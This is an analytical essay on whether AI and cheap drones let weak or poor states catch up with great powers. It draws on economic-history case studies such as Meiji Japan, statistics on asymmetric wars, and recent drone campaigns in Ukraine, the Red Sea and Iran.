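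Ding answers that he is interested in productivity as well as size, and cites Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. He notes that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 per cent of American GDP per head and 71 per cent of American GDP. These figures cannot be on the same basis, because Japan had about half as many people as America, so 85 per cent of American GDP per head would give it only about 43 per cent of American GDP. The 71 per cent figure reflects an unusually strong yen.

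Exchange rates matter just as much for China. Ding puts its GDP at about 65 per cent of America's, and it has four times as many people, so on Beckley's formula it scores

0.65² ÷ 4 ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent of the American score. The same formula, with 71 per cent of American GDP and half the people, makes Japan in the 1990s the equal of the United States. That is hard to believe, so the formula cannot settle whether China is a weaker challenger than Japan was.

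Kang's point about population applies to the United States too. In 1913 it had about 97 million people, compared with 67 million in Germany and 45 million in Britain. It also had abundant land, coal and oil. Its huge home market made it worthwhile to build machines that produced thousands of identical parts. The wide diffusion of technology may have been partly a result of America's size, not a separate cause of its rise.

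None of the countries in these cases was both small and poor. Britain had far fewer people than France but was richer per head. The United States already had more people than Britain in 1870 and produced nearly 80 per cent as much per head. Ding chose only countries among the six strongest of their time, so his case studies show which great power takes the lead, but not how a weak state becomes a great power.

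### Meiji Japan

Japan after 1868 is the best example of a poor state that rose by adopting technology. That year, a group of reformers overthrew the military government and ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor. Brezis and colleagues put Japan's GDP per head in 1870 at $251, about a quarter of Britain's $972. Japan was not a small country, though, since its 34 million people slightly outnumbered Britain's.

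The new government sent a large mission to study America and Europe, hired foreign engineers and teachers, and made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872. The next year it opened an engineering college under a Scottish principal, Henry Dyer, and the college's graduates gradually replaced the expensive foreigners. This fits Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers, and the government's role fits Gerschenkron's account of what late industrialisers need.

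Cotton spinning came close to the leapfrogging model. British mills mostly used the mule, a machine that needed skilled, well-paid operators. A newer American machine, the ring spindle, was simpler to run but less suited to the fine yarn in which Britain specialised. Japanese mills had little experience to lose and could hire young women at low wages, so they had switched almost entirely to rings by about 1900. In 1913 roughly four fifths of British spindles were still on mules. Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth in the 1930s.

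Industrial progress also paid for Japan's military strength, though some of that strength came from abroad. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. British shipyards built all six of the battleships it had at the start of the war with Russia, and foreign loans paid for about 40 per cent of that war. Russia had about three times Japan's population but had to supply its army along a mostly single-track railway thousands of kilometres long. Japan won control of Korea and southern Manchuria, but it was close to exhaustion and received no payment from Russia.

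Japan's economic rise took much longer. In 1950, after its defeat in the Second World War, its GDP per head was only 28 per cent of Britain's. It passed Britain's within the next three decades, a century after the reforms began. Few other poor countries have matched this. Qing China and the Ottoman Empire also bought foreign ships, guns and machinery in the nineteenth century, with much less success, so access to the technology was not enough.

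### Does AI meet the conditions for leapfrogging?

AI has plenty of room to improve, but it fits the leapfrogging model's other conditions badly. Wages do differ enormously between countries, but when a machine replaces workers, the high-wage country has more reason to adopt it. If an AI system can do one person's job for 80 a year, it saves 20 where the worker earns 100 and loses 20 where the worker earns 60. The model also treats labour as the only cost, whereas AI needs chips, and low wages don't make imported chips cheaper.

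The leading country, the United States, has not rejected AI either. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as the companies that dominate frontier models, and all four are American. Google and Meta were also among the most successful companies of the internet age, and their experience with software and data centres was very useful in AI.

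*US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* (Chow, 2026) reports a Hong Kong academic's view that China's strengths in energy and industrial uses of AI could erode the American lead. That is plausible, but China is already the world's largest manufacturer. If its experience of running factories helps it use AI in them, it will be building on an existing advantage rather than leapfrogging.

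AI also breaks the economic model's assumption that experience stays within one country. Much of what an AI developer learns ends up in a model's weights, which some developers publish. Poor countries can then catch up by borrowing technology, as Gerschenkron expected. But firms in the leading country can download the same weights, so borrowing them doesn't put poor countries ahead.

Leapfrogging is more likely in particular services. A diagnostic program that is worse than an American specialist may still be much better than what a rural clinic has now. A country with few doctors might therefore use such programs widely and learn to organise health care around them while richer countries hesitate. This could greatly improve people's lives, but it would take many such cases to change which country leads the world economy.

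Any military gains from AI would probably also depend on a strong economy. In *Engines of Power*, an article summarised on Ding's *Research* page, Ding and Allan Dafoe conclude from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies affect armies broadly but slowly, and favour those that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. Few small or poor states have such a base.

### Ding on the United States and China

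China is a large power but still much poorer per head than the United States, so it is the obvious test case for Ding's theory. In his October 2025 reply to the reviewers, Ding says the United States is well placed to win the race to spread AI through its economy. He worries that American policymakers think in terms of leading sectors and focus on stopping inventions from reaching China. Turning away Chinese students, for example, would reduce the number of AI engineers in the United States.

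Ding has kept to this view. *China vs. USA* (2026), which reproduces part of an interview from early this year, describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades. *China's AI Implementation Gap* gives his reasons for doubting China in more detail: its slow adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. More recent figures are shaky. *ChinAI #323*, an issue of his newsletter, repeats a Chinese article's estimate that no more than 15 per cent of Chinese companies will adopt AI, but he could not find a source for it.

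Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, are also pessimistic about China, but they blame weak demand, excess industrial capacity and falling prices. If customers are not buying, a firm has little reason to invest in producing more, however many engineers it can hire. Other observers think China is already ahead in putting AI to use, but Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), suspects they exaggerate its lead. He separates the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI at home and abroad, and a country could win one and lose another.

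Ding's argument about skills may also apply less to AI than to earlier technologies. Steam engines needed trained mechanics to install them, but an AI agent can write software and help a firm connect it to its existing systems. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own spread because it can replace workers. If so, a shortage of engineers would hold back China and poorer countries less than Ding expects, and access to chips and electricity would matter more.

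## How often do weaker sides win once the failures are counted?

Historians remember Cnut and Chinggis Khan because they won. Most weak peoples who attacked a stronger neighbour lost, and many are mentioned only briefly in the victor's chronicles or left no trace. Because of this selection effect, we can't use a list of famous upsets to estimate how often upsets happen, or how much a new technology raises the odds.

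Suppose 100 weak peoples with a new weapon attack great powers and 6 win, while 300 without it attack and 3 win. The weapon has raised the chance of victory sixfold, from 1 per cent to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the peoples who had it still failed. Someone who studies only the nine winners will find the weapon in two thirds of the cases and may wrongly conclude that it usually brings victory.

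The steppe north of China allows a rough count of cases. Between the third century BC and the eighteenth century AD, nine peoples dominated large parts of it: the Xiongnu, Xianbei, Rouran, Turks, Uighurs, Khitans, Mongols, Oirats and Dzungars. All had mounted archers, but only the Mongols conquered all of China. A branch of the Xianbei ruled much of the north for about 150 years, and the Khitans held a strip around modern Beijing. Barfield (1989), in *The Perilous Frontier*, argues that most steppe rulers did not want to govern Chinese farmers, because they could get silk and grain by threatening the government that did. So some of the nine may never have tried to conquer China. Nomads did better further west, where the Parthians and later the Seljuks took Persia. The list also leaves out the many tribes that never dominated a large part of the steppe.

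### Wars since 1800

The best-known count of modern wars comes from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, used a database of wars that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's score because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if

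(population × soldiers of stronger side) ÷ 2 ≥ 5 × (population × soldiers of weaker side)

A state just meets this threshold with only 3.2 times its rival's population and 3.2 times its soldiers, because multiplying the two ratios gives it about ten times the score. The gap in Vietnam was far wider. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people to North Vietnam's 19 million and roughly ten times as many soldiers, so its score was about 50 times as high even after halving.

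Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) extended the count to 2003. The weaker side won 57 of 200 wars, or 28.5 per cent, and its share of wins rose steadily.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

The weaker side's win rate depends heavily on what counts as a win. In the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft treated stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so a weak state could "win" just by surviving. The rate also depends on when the wars are counted. The other two of the 200 wars are the American-led invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The totals add up only if both were counted as victories for the stronger side, although the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

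The database also misses victories that cost few lives. The Soviet Union took over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 after they gave in to its threats, and none of these takeovers is listed as a war. Weak states that expect to lose often give in, so the wars that are fought probably overrepresent those in which the weaker side had a good chance.

### Unequal stakes and mismatched strategies

An older explanation for these upsets, which Long also gives, is that the weaker side has more to lose. Drawing on the American war in Vietnam and the French war in Algeria, Mack (1975) argues in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that if the great power does not win quickly, voters or rival politicians press it to withdraw because it has less at stake.

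Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often persuade themselves that a small war is vital. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 partly because it believed its sea route to India depended on the Cape. Unequal stakes also don't easily explain the trend, because a colonial war in 1830 was no more vital to the great power than one in 1960.

He argues that the result depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will. Weak states usually do the latter through guerrilla warfare, and strong states do it by attacking civilians or the places that shelter the guerrillas. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which their approaches differed.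 Wars of the second kind also lasted longer, at 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, from 1830 to 1859, shows why a mismatch takes so long to resolve. Russian columns could not catch fighters who attacked from the forests of Chechnya and then retreated into them. The Russians eventually cut down enough forest to bring heavy guns up to the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

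The evidence that strategy affects who wins is better than the evidence that it caused the rise in weaker-side victories. Wars with mismatched strategies rose from 5.9 per cent of wars in 1800–1849 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–1998. If weaker sides win 24 per cent of matched wars and 63 per cent of mismatched ones, this change should have raised their overall share of victories from about 26 per cent to 33 per cent. Their share actually rose from 12 per cent to 51 per cent, so most of the increase must have other causes. Arreguín-Toft also had to judge which strategy each side used, and in 39 of 173 wars there was more than one combination to choose from.

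Technology may be one of the other causes. In the nineteenth century, European armies often had much better weapons than the peoples they attacked. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Modern rifles and explosives later spread to poorer countries and made them harder to occupy. But nationalism spread at about the same time, and during the Cold War the superpowers armed each other's enemies. Arreguín-Toft's figures cannot separate these causes, because he did not measure technology. He treated it as something that multiplies or divides a state's power, so his data do not distinguish a guerrilla army with anti-aircraft missiles from one with old rifles.

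### How well measures of power predict winners

Population multiplied by soldiers is a crude measure of power, but the standard alternative is not much better. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, averages a country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. To compare two countries, researchers usually calculate

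capability ratio = CINC of country A ÷ (CINC of country A + CINC of country B)

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested this ratio on disputes in which states threatened or used force, and found that it predicted outcomes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to combine the same data more flexibly, and the new score improved on guessing by about ten times as much. That can still be a modest improvement. If the ratio cut prediction errors by 1 per cent, for example, the new score would cut them by only 10 per cent.

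This is weak evidence for the importance of technology. CINC omits much of what decides a dispute, including weapons but also strategy, allies, will and distance. The improvement also came from using the same data better, without adding any on military technology.

Carroll and Kenkel used their score to repeat an earlier analysis of when states fight. They found that conflict is most likely when the state that gets less from the current arrangement is also much stronger than the other. This is consistent with the suspicion that weak states with a grievance usually put up with it. The weak states that fight are therefore unlikely to be typical, and their record is poor evidence of how an average weak state would do.

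Beckley found that his own measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, predicted who won disputes and wars better than gross measures such as CINC. He also examined long rivalries in which the two kinds of measure rank the two sides differently, such as the one between Britain and China after 1839. China's economy was larger than Britain's when the First Opium War began, but Britain won easily.

Economists and political scientists disagree about how much to subtract for a large population when measuring a country's power. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, explains *surplus domestic product*, a measure that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. It is a country's GDP minus the cost of keeping everyone alive at the barest level. Suppose subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year. A country of 100 million people with a GDP of $1 trillion then has a surplus of $900 billion,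 and a country of 10 million with the same GDP has $990 billion. The smaller country is only 10 per cent stronger on this measure, while Beckley's formula makes it ten times as strong.

According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley argued in an earlier study of how well armies perform in battle that a poor country can spend heavily on its army and still lose to a rich one, because it lacks the technology, infrastructure and educated people to use the money well. Once he took GDP per head into account, democracy and Western culture no longer explained why some armies were better. He treated Vietnam as an exception.

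This work suggests that being poor is a greater military handicap than being small. It cannot show how much of the handicap is due to technology, because rich countries also have healthier recruits, better schools and better roads.

### Biddle on how armies fight

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, doubts that either numbers or equipment explains who wins most battles. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that soldiers can survive only by using what he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while other troops fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Defenders also hide and spread out, with positions arranged in depth and reserves behind them. Each generation of weapons inflicts heavier losses on armies that can't do all this, while armies that can lose far fewer soldiers, so better technology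 widens the gap between skilled and unskilled forces.

One of Biddle's tests compares two offensives in which the usual explanations predict the wrong result. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British in northern France with almost no tanks, at a time when machine guns and barbed wire were supposed to make defence unbeatable. They advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked the Germans near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and complete control of the air. They lost hundreds of tanks, advanced about 11 kilometres and did not break through.

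Biddle explains both results by how the armies fought. The Germans of 1918 used small groups that went round strongpoints, while the British had put too many men near the front. In 1944 the German defences were deep and well hidden, and British tanks attacked in dense formations without enough infantry. These cases are useful because the attackers at Caen had the advantage in both numbers and technology. But they are only two battles, and luck contributed. In 1918, for example, thick fog hid the German infantry on the first morning.

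Freedman (2005), in *A Theory of Battle or a Theory of War?*, points to a wider limitation, which is that an army can win most of its battles and still lose the war, as the Americans did in Vietnam. Germany also lost the First World War less than eight months after its breakthrough. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, question whether a twentieth-century pattern will continue if sensors and precision weapons keep improving. Soldiers who can no longer hide would lose much of the protection that the modern system gives them.

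If Biddle is right, a small power can gain more from good training than from a new weapon, and training is usually cheaper. But the method depends on junior officers making their own decisions, and many governments do not trust them to. Beckley's results suggest the method is also easier for countries with well-educated recruits.

### Holding out is common, conquest is rare

Arreguín-Toft assumes that the stronger side attacked, which was usually true. A victory for the weaker side therefore mostly meant that an invader or colonial ruler gave up. Algeria won independence from France in 1962, North Vietnam outlasted the Americans, and Afghan guerrillas outlasted the Soviet army, which left in 1989. All three fought on their own ground, and none occupied any of its opponent's territory. Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan were still poor decades later.

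Weak states have seldom started wars against much stronger ones. T. V. Paul, in *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), counted 20 such wars between 394 BC and 1993, although he required only twice the weaker side's power. He studied six closely:

| War | Weaker side that attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Japan | Won control of Korea and southern Manchuria |
| Pacific War, 1941–45 | Japan | Total defeat |
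| Korean War, from 1950 | China | Stalemate |
| Second Kashmir War, 1965 | Pakistan | Stalemate |
| October War, 1973 | Egypt | Lost ground in the end, but recovered Sinai by treaty |
| Falklands War, 1982 | Argentina | Defeat |

Only Japan in 1904 clearly won, and it gained a sphere of influence, not control of Russia. In the other wars, the attackers mostly wanted limited territory or a better bargaining position.

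A small state can sometimes overthrow the government of a much larger neighbour. In 1996 Rwanda, which had about 6 million people, invaded Zaire, which had about 45 million. It fought alongside Zairean rebels, with help from other countries, and they took the capital within eight months. But Zaire was not a great power, and it was a collapsing state whose soldiers often went unpaid. Rwanda could not control the government it had helped to install, which turned against it in 1998.

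A new technology is most likely to help a small or poor state hold out against a stronger one, since weak states already do this fairly often. Conquering a great power, as the Mongols did in China, is very rare, even among other peoples who had the same horses and bows.

### How long technological leads last

A small power that attempts conquest has to finish before its opponent catches up. Estimates of how long catching up takes differ because the studies compare different countries. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) found that in races between leading states, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the nearest rival was usually a few months to a few years behind. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 mostly civilian technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention,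 though the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

Military leads over a main rival have varied from months to decades:

| Innovation | First user | A main rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Ocean-going armoured warship | France, 1860 | Britain, 1861 | About 1 year |
| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 18 months |
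| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | Under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Advanced stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years |
| Breech-loading army rifle | Prussia, 1841 | France, 1866 | 25 years |

These examples are also a biased sample, because they include only innovations that the rival eventually copied. They still suggest that a small power should expect any lead to be short, because great powers are usually among the first to adopt useful innovations. An armoured warship, for instance, gave France a lead over the Royal Navy for only about a year.

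Prussia's rifle gave it a much longer lead. Soldiers could load it lying down and fire several times as fast as men with muzzle-loaders. Other armies knew about it but worried that their troops would waste ammunition. In 1866 Prussia, with about 19 million people, defeated Austria, with about 35 million, in seven weeks. France adopted a better rifle that year, with roughly twice the range, but Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71 with better artillery and a faster mobilisation.

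## Have cheap drones and AI cyber tools narrowed the gap between weak and strong states?

For about two decades after the Gulf War of 1991, the United States had a near-monopoly on long-range precision weapons. According to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024), this was because a country needed satellites or aircraft to find targets, expensive missiles and planes to hit them, and highly trained people to make it all work together. Satellite navigation, commercial satellite images and cheap electronics have since put basic long-range precision weapons within reach of weak states and even armed groups.

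Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap weapons accurate enough to hit chosen targets. One example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that can fly up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on impact. Horowitz and Kahn put its price at $20,000 to $50,000 in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*. Another example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a soldier or vehicle by watching video from its camera. Many FPV drones cost a few hundred dollars.

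### What it costs to stop a drone

A cheap weapon does most for a weak state when stopping it costs much more than launching it. For a drone attack,

cost exchange = (price of interceptor × interceptors fired at each drone) ÷ price of drone

Horowitz and Kahn compare a $35,000 Shahed drone with two American interceptors, the Patriot missile at about $4 million and the smaller Coyote at $125,000. Ukraine makes much cheaper interceptors, which are small drones. Broad Horizon, a minor online publication, prices them at $1,000 to $2,500 and says they account for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds brought down. In the table, a defender fires one interceptor at each of 100 Shaheds, which cost the attacker $3.5 million in total.

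| Interceptor | Price | Cost of 100 | Compared with the cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $400 million | 114 times as much |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $12.5 million | 3.6 times as much |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | $250,000 | One fourteenth as much |

Cheap interceptors can therefore reverse the result. A defender would spend as much as the attacker only if it sent 14 of the Ukrainian drones after each Shahed. But it needs radar to find the Shaheds and trained crews near their route. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that sharing data between countries and standardising equipment matter more than the price of the interceptor.

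The Patriot comparison is also an extreme case. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that armies generally save Patriots for missiles and use aircraft or short-range weapons against drones. Ballistic missiles are the harder problem because there is no cheap way to stop them.

A rich defender can also afford to spend far more on each interceptor than the attacker spends on each drone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces in 2024, about 126 times Iran's $7.9 billion. Even if a Patriot costs 114 times as much as a Shahed, trading one for the other would take about the same share of each country's budget. Production speed is a tighter limit than money. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Russia aims to build up to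 1,000 of its version of the Shahed every day.

Drones can be worth launching even if most of them fail. If a defender shoots down 80 of 100 Shaheds, the attacker has paid $175,000 for each one that gets through. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $3.5 million, although it carries a much larger warhead.

### Ukraine against Russia

When Russia invaded in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population and about nine times its GDP. Ukraine made up for part of this disadvantage with drones. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

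Drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to a Latvian intelligence service cited in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from Ukrainian drones between January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reporting a high number, but it says it has video of every strike.

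Ukraine has also used small drones against Russia's most valuable aircraft. On 1 June 2025 its security service launched 117 of them from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, many of them bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten, which is closer to what satellite images showed. Even ten was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of the types involved. But Russia's remaining bombers went on firing missiles, and Ukraine had needed about 18 months to prepare the attack. After the raid, it nevertheless became the new conventional wisdom that expensive crewed weapons were obsolete, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*.

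Ukraine has held off Russia, a much stronger state, for nearly five years. Its sea drones and missiles drove the Russian fleet from the western Black Sea, which allowed grain exports to resume. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* finds that the balance of drone forces shifted in Ukraine's favour in 2026.

However, Russia still occupies roughly one fifth of Ukraine, and heavy losses have not made it stop. Ukraine's general staff put Russian dead and wounded at a record 68,104 in November 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*). *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) describes Russian commanders who had to keep attacking to meet deadlines while their government negotiated in Abu Dhabi.

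### The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis are an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, one of the poorest countries in the world. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea to pressure Israel over its war in Gaza. They used missiles, unmanned boats and drones of Iranian design, some of which they built themselves.

By July 2025 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 ships and sunk four. That is a tiny share of world shipping, but most large container lines began sending their ships round Africa instead of through the Red Sea. Horowitz and Schwartz put the cost to shipping companies and the US Navy in the billions of dollars. France's Jeune École had hoped to scare off British merchant shipping in much the same way with cruisers, but these proved far too expensive.

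The United States bombed the Houthis for seven weeks in the spring of 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion. It then accepted a truce in which the Houthis agreed not to attack American ships but made no promise about Israel. So the Houthis held off a great power, though one with little at stake in Yemen. They did not force Israel to end the war in Gaza, and Israeli air strikes wrecked much of their main port and killed their prime minister.

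### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran is much larger than Ukraine or Yemen, but its air force is obsolete, so it relies on missiles and drones. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, it launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all the drones and most of the missiles. But the fighting depleted American stocks of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Iran's arsenal did not deter the attack on Iran or protect its nuclear sites.

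The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. CSIS reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. Iran's launches then fell sharply as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed its launchers and stockpiles. Some Gulf states reported stopping 80 to 90 per cent of what Iran fired at them. JINSA, an American institute that supports close military ties with Israel, puts the share stopped over the whole war at more than 90 per cent, but it found that Iran's cheapest weapons caused the most disruption.

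CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* concludes that Iran used drones more to disrupt infrastructure and use up interceptors than to destroy its enemies' forces. Iran had some success. According to figures in Small Wars Journal, the United States had 2,330 of the latest Patriot interceptors before the war and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in 39 days. At the 2025 rate of production, Lockheed would need about two years to replace them.

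Iran's greatest success was in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 per cent of the world's oil. Boot's *Was It Worth It?* describes how Iran used drones, missiles and mines to stop almost all traffic there. Geography helped a great deal, because Iran's coast runs along the strait and distance barely weakened its forces. Iran didn't have to sink many ships to keep tanker owners away.

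A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum of understanding in June, in which Washington offered sanctions relief and reconstruction money. Boot calls the war a "grievous defeat" for President Trump, but Chatham House's *Will the US–Iran ceasefire hold?* (2026) finds no clear winner. Iran's government survived and kept some bargaining power, but the country came out economically weaker. Iran lost at least 3,375 people, while the United States lost 13 troops.

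Iran's arms industry also suffered badly. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile sites and more than 20 drone sites targeted since 2024. Iran may still be able to assemble hundreds or even thousands of weapons from stored parts, but improving them or developing new ones will be much harder.

The deal did not end the fighting. In July Trump reportedly called off another major attack because interceptors were in short supply, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). If so, this is the best evidence from the war that precise mass can hold off a great power, because Iran's weapons had used up the interceptors that American forces would have needed. But CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* notes that Iranian attacks never reduced the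 pace of American operations. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). American ships were blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the strait.

### What AI adds to drones

Most drones in these wars have depended on a radio link to a human pilot or on satellite navigation, and an enemy can jam both. Some drones are connected to the pilot by a long fibre-optic cable instead. Others carry software that can recognise a target. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software follows its image, and the drone can finish the last part of the flight even if jamming cuts the connection. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in the June 2025 raid on the bomber bases switched to AI when they lost their signal.

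Evidence on how much this improves accuracy is thin. The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The money saved could be large:

cost per hit = price of drone ÷ share that hit

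A $500 drone that hits its target 15 per cent of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. If guidance software and a better processor raise the price to $700 and the hit rate to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls to about $930. But Bondar's figures come largely from people who develop and use the systems, not from controlled trials, and results would vary with the target and the weather. The gain is also unlikely to stay with one side. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that used AI to find targets and ran on an American-designed processor.

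AI also helps armies analyse targets, which favours strong states. *The Faceless War* (Carneiro Júnior, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which processes drone and sensor data for American commanders. Fortune (2026) reported that American forces used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to recommend targets in the 2026 war. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though most came from a list that planners had drawn up before the war. Faster targeting is most useful to a state with hundreds of aircraft ready to strike, and Iran had few ways to use it.

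### Copying, Chinese parts and foreign money

Great powers have been quick to copy cheap drones. The United States took apart a Shahed, had its own version, LUCAS, in service within about eighteen months, and used it against Iran in the first wave of attacks in 2026. Russia bought Shaheds from Iran, then built its own. It launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. Russian FPV drones also made supply roads near Pokrovsk so dangerous that Ukrainian soldiers had to carry supplies on foot, the Institute for the Study of War reported.

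Countermeasures have improved too. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which draws on research by RUSI, a British defence institute, reports that nearly 70 per cent of the American guided rockets Ukraine fired in 2022 hit their targets, compared with around 30 per cent in 2023–24 and often only about 8 per cent in 2025. Ukraine may have to launch more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences around an important target. *Precise Mass in Action*, a study in the RUSI Journal, still concludes that such drones can have a strategic effect on the defender. They do so partly by forcing a large country to protect many refineries and depots, just as Viking ships forced kings to guard a long coast.

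A great power can have the money for new weapons and still be slow to adopt them. Horowitz and Kahn calculate that the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. This fits Horowitz's view that large forces are slow to change when their existing weapons work well. But a rich state can still buy more cheap drones than a poor one, and it can combine them with submarines and stealth aircraft that a poor state cannot build.

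Another weakness is that most small drones use Chinese motors, batteries, cameras or magnets. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* argues that China, possibly alone, has mastered the whole supply chain and could make more drones than the rest of the world combined. China has already used its control over parts against Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had to ration batteries after China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024. Ukrainian firms have begun to make FPV drones without Chinese parts, but a poor state without Ukraine's engineers would find that difficult.

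Ukraine also depends on foreign money. The Australian Army Research Centre thought Ukraine could double its drone output in 2026 if international funding allowed. Euromaidan Press argues that Russia can keep fighting only with China's support, and Ukraine only with the support of Western countries other than the United States. The Houthis relied on Iran for designs and parts. We therefore can't tell from these cases how well a weak state would do alone.

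### Do drones produce stalemate?

Stephen Biddle, whose work on twentieth-century battles stresses training and tactics over equipment, thinks the war in Ukraine resembles past wars more than it breaks with them. His 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Back in the Trenches*, compares its losses with those of the world wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost a large share of their tanks, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. Attacks in Ukraine had also succeeded in some places and failed in others with much the same weapons. Biddle concluded that the results depended mainly on how well each side dispersed, used cover and prepared its defences in depth.

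Biddle was writing before drones caused most of the casualties, so his figures on losses don't cover what has happened since. Michael Kofman, a military analyst quoted by Noahpinion, describes a "kill zone" that reaches 20 to 25 kilometres behind the front, where drones and artillery can hit almost anything that moves. Very few infantry hold the forward positions. This is a larger change than Biddle described, but soldiers have responded by spreading out and hiding even more, as his theory would predict.

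Fog and rain still make drones less effective. The daily count of Russian troops hit by Ukraine's drone forces fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked in fog on 13 November, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

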